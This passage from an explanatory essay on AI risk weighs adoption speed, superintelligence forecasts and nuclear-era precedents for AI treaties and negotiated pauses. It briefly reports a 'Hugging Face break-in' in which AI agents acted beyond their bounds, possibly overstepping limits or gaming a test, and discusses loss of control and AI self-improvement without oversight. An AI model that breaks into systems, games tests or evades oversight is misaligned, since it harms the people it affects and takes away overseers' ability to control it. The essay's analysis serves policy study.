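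Others point to slow adoption. The Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that widely useful technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread, and that countries gain more from absorbing them than from inventing them. Anthropic accepts that even an AI able to improve itself would not immediately change how factories and markets work. For example, finding out what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, however intelligent the AI.

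But slow adoption is weak evidence of how fast the most capable systems are improving. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI software, from the broad ones that most businesses need, and the narrow abilities could improve much faster. A loss of control could also begin inside a laboratory, as the Hugging Face break-in did, before any customer had used the model. Slow adoption therefore mainly delays the harms that come through adoption, such as mass unemployment and the gradual loss of human influence.

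Makrehchi proposes several tests for whether AI remains an ordinary technology. One is whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years or break down within months. Another is whether AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight. According to METR, they don't yet, so AI is still ordinary by that test. But by the time AI fails this test, the period in which people could easily intervene may be nearly over, which limits the test's use as a warning.

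### Forecasts of powerful AI

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, gave a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence when run with the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced one of those assumptions with their own measurement, the median moved to late 2028, and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46 to 69 per cent. They describe this as naive extrapolation, which assumes that the kinds of judgement they did not measure, such as choosing problems, will improve as fast as the kind they did.

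Other informed people expect a much longer wait. In Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation becoming fully automatable, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

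These forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. An AI could train its successor long before it could do the work of every lawyer and accountant. But the survey's two dates for nearly the same event are 69 years apart, so a question's wording can affect a forecast more than the evidence does.

Clark and his colleagues see unreleased models, so they may know something that the surveyed researchers didn't. They also work for a company that raises money on the promise of rapid progress. With dates this far apart, it makes sense for governments to prepare for the early ones without counting on them, since a verification system may be useless if it is two years late, and having it ready twenty years too soon would only waste some money.

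### AI without a Hiroshima

On 6 August 1945 one bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and within days most of the world had heard of it. The Modern War Institute contrasts this with superintelligence, which people might recognise only gradually, especially if it doesn't resemble human intelligence. Even after the first Soviet nuclear test, some senior American officials doubted, or didn't want to believe, that their monopoly was over until they saw further evidence.

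AI incidents leave much more room for doubt than Hiroshima did. After the Hugging Face break-in, the investigators and OpenAI gave different accounts of why the agents had acted as they did, and one can read the incident as software trying too hard to pass a test. The White House and six companies signed their accord eleven weeks after Hugging Face shut the agents out. This was quick by nuclear standards, but the accord was voluntary and not binding.

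Hiroshima is a mixed precedent for the hope that a clear warning about AI would bring governments together. Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's view that from 1944 to 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive, largely because the bomb was so spectacular. Baruch presented his plan only ten months after Hiroshima. But the bombing also helped persuade Stalin that he needed a bomb of his own, and the period ended without an agreement. An AI disaster that revealed a new military power might likewise make rivals rush to acquire it.

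The Cuban missile crisis had a better result, although no nuclear weapon went off. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in under ten months. By then both governments had nuclear weapons and both had feared for their own safety, whereas in 1945 only one side had the bomb. Diplomats had also been discussing a test ban since 1958, so they could agree on a treaty quickly once they set aside the dispute over underground tests.

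Ten months may be too long to negotiate a treaty on AI. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow more than fivefold in that time, and a treaty drafted in response to one set of systems will apply to very different ones. Whether a warning comes early enough also depends on the type of danger. Misuse will probably cause some smaller disasters before a very large one, but a gradual loss of human influence may never alarm everyone at once, and a sudden loss of control may leave no time to respond.

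One answer is to negotiate a pause in advance. Anthropic wants developers and governments to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A prepared agreement could take effect within days of a warning. But governments would have to accept its terms before the warning came, when they feel the least pressure to do so. They would also need a trigger clear enough that a company could not deny after an incident that it had been met.
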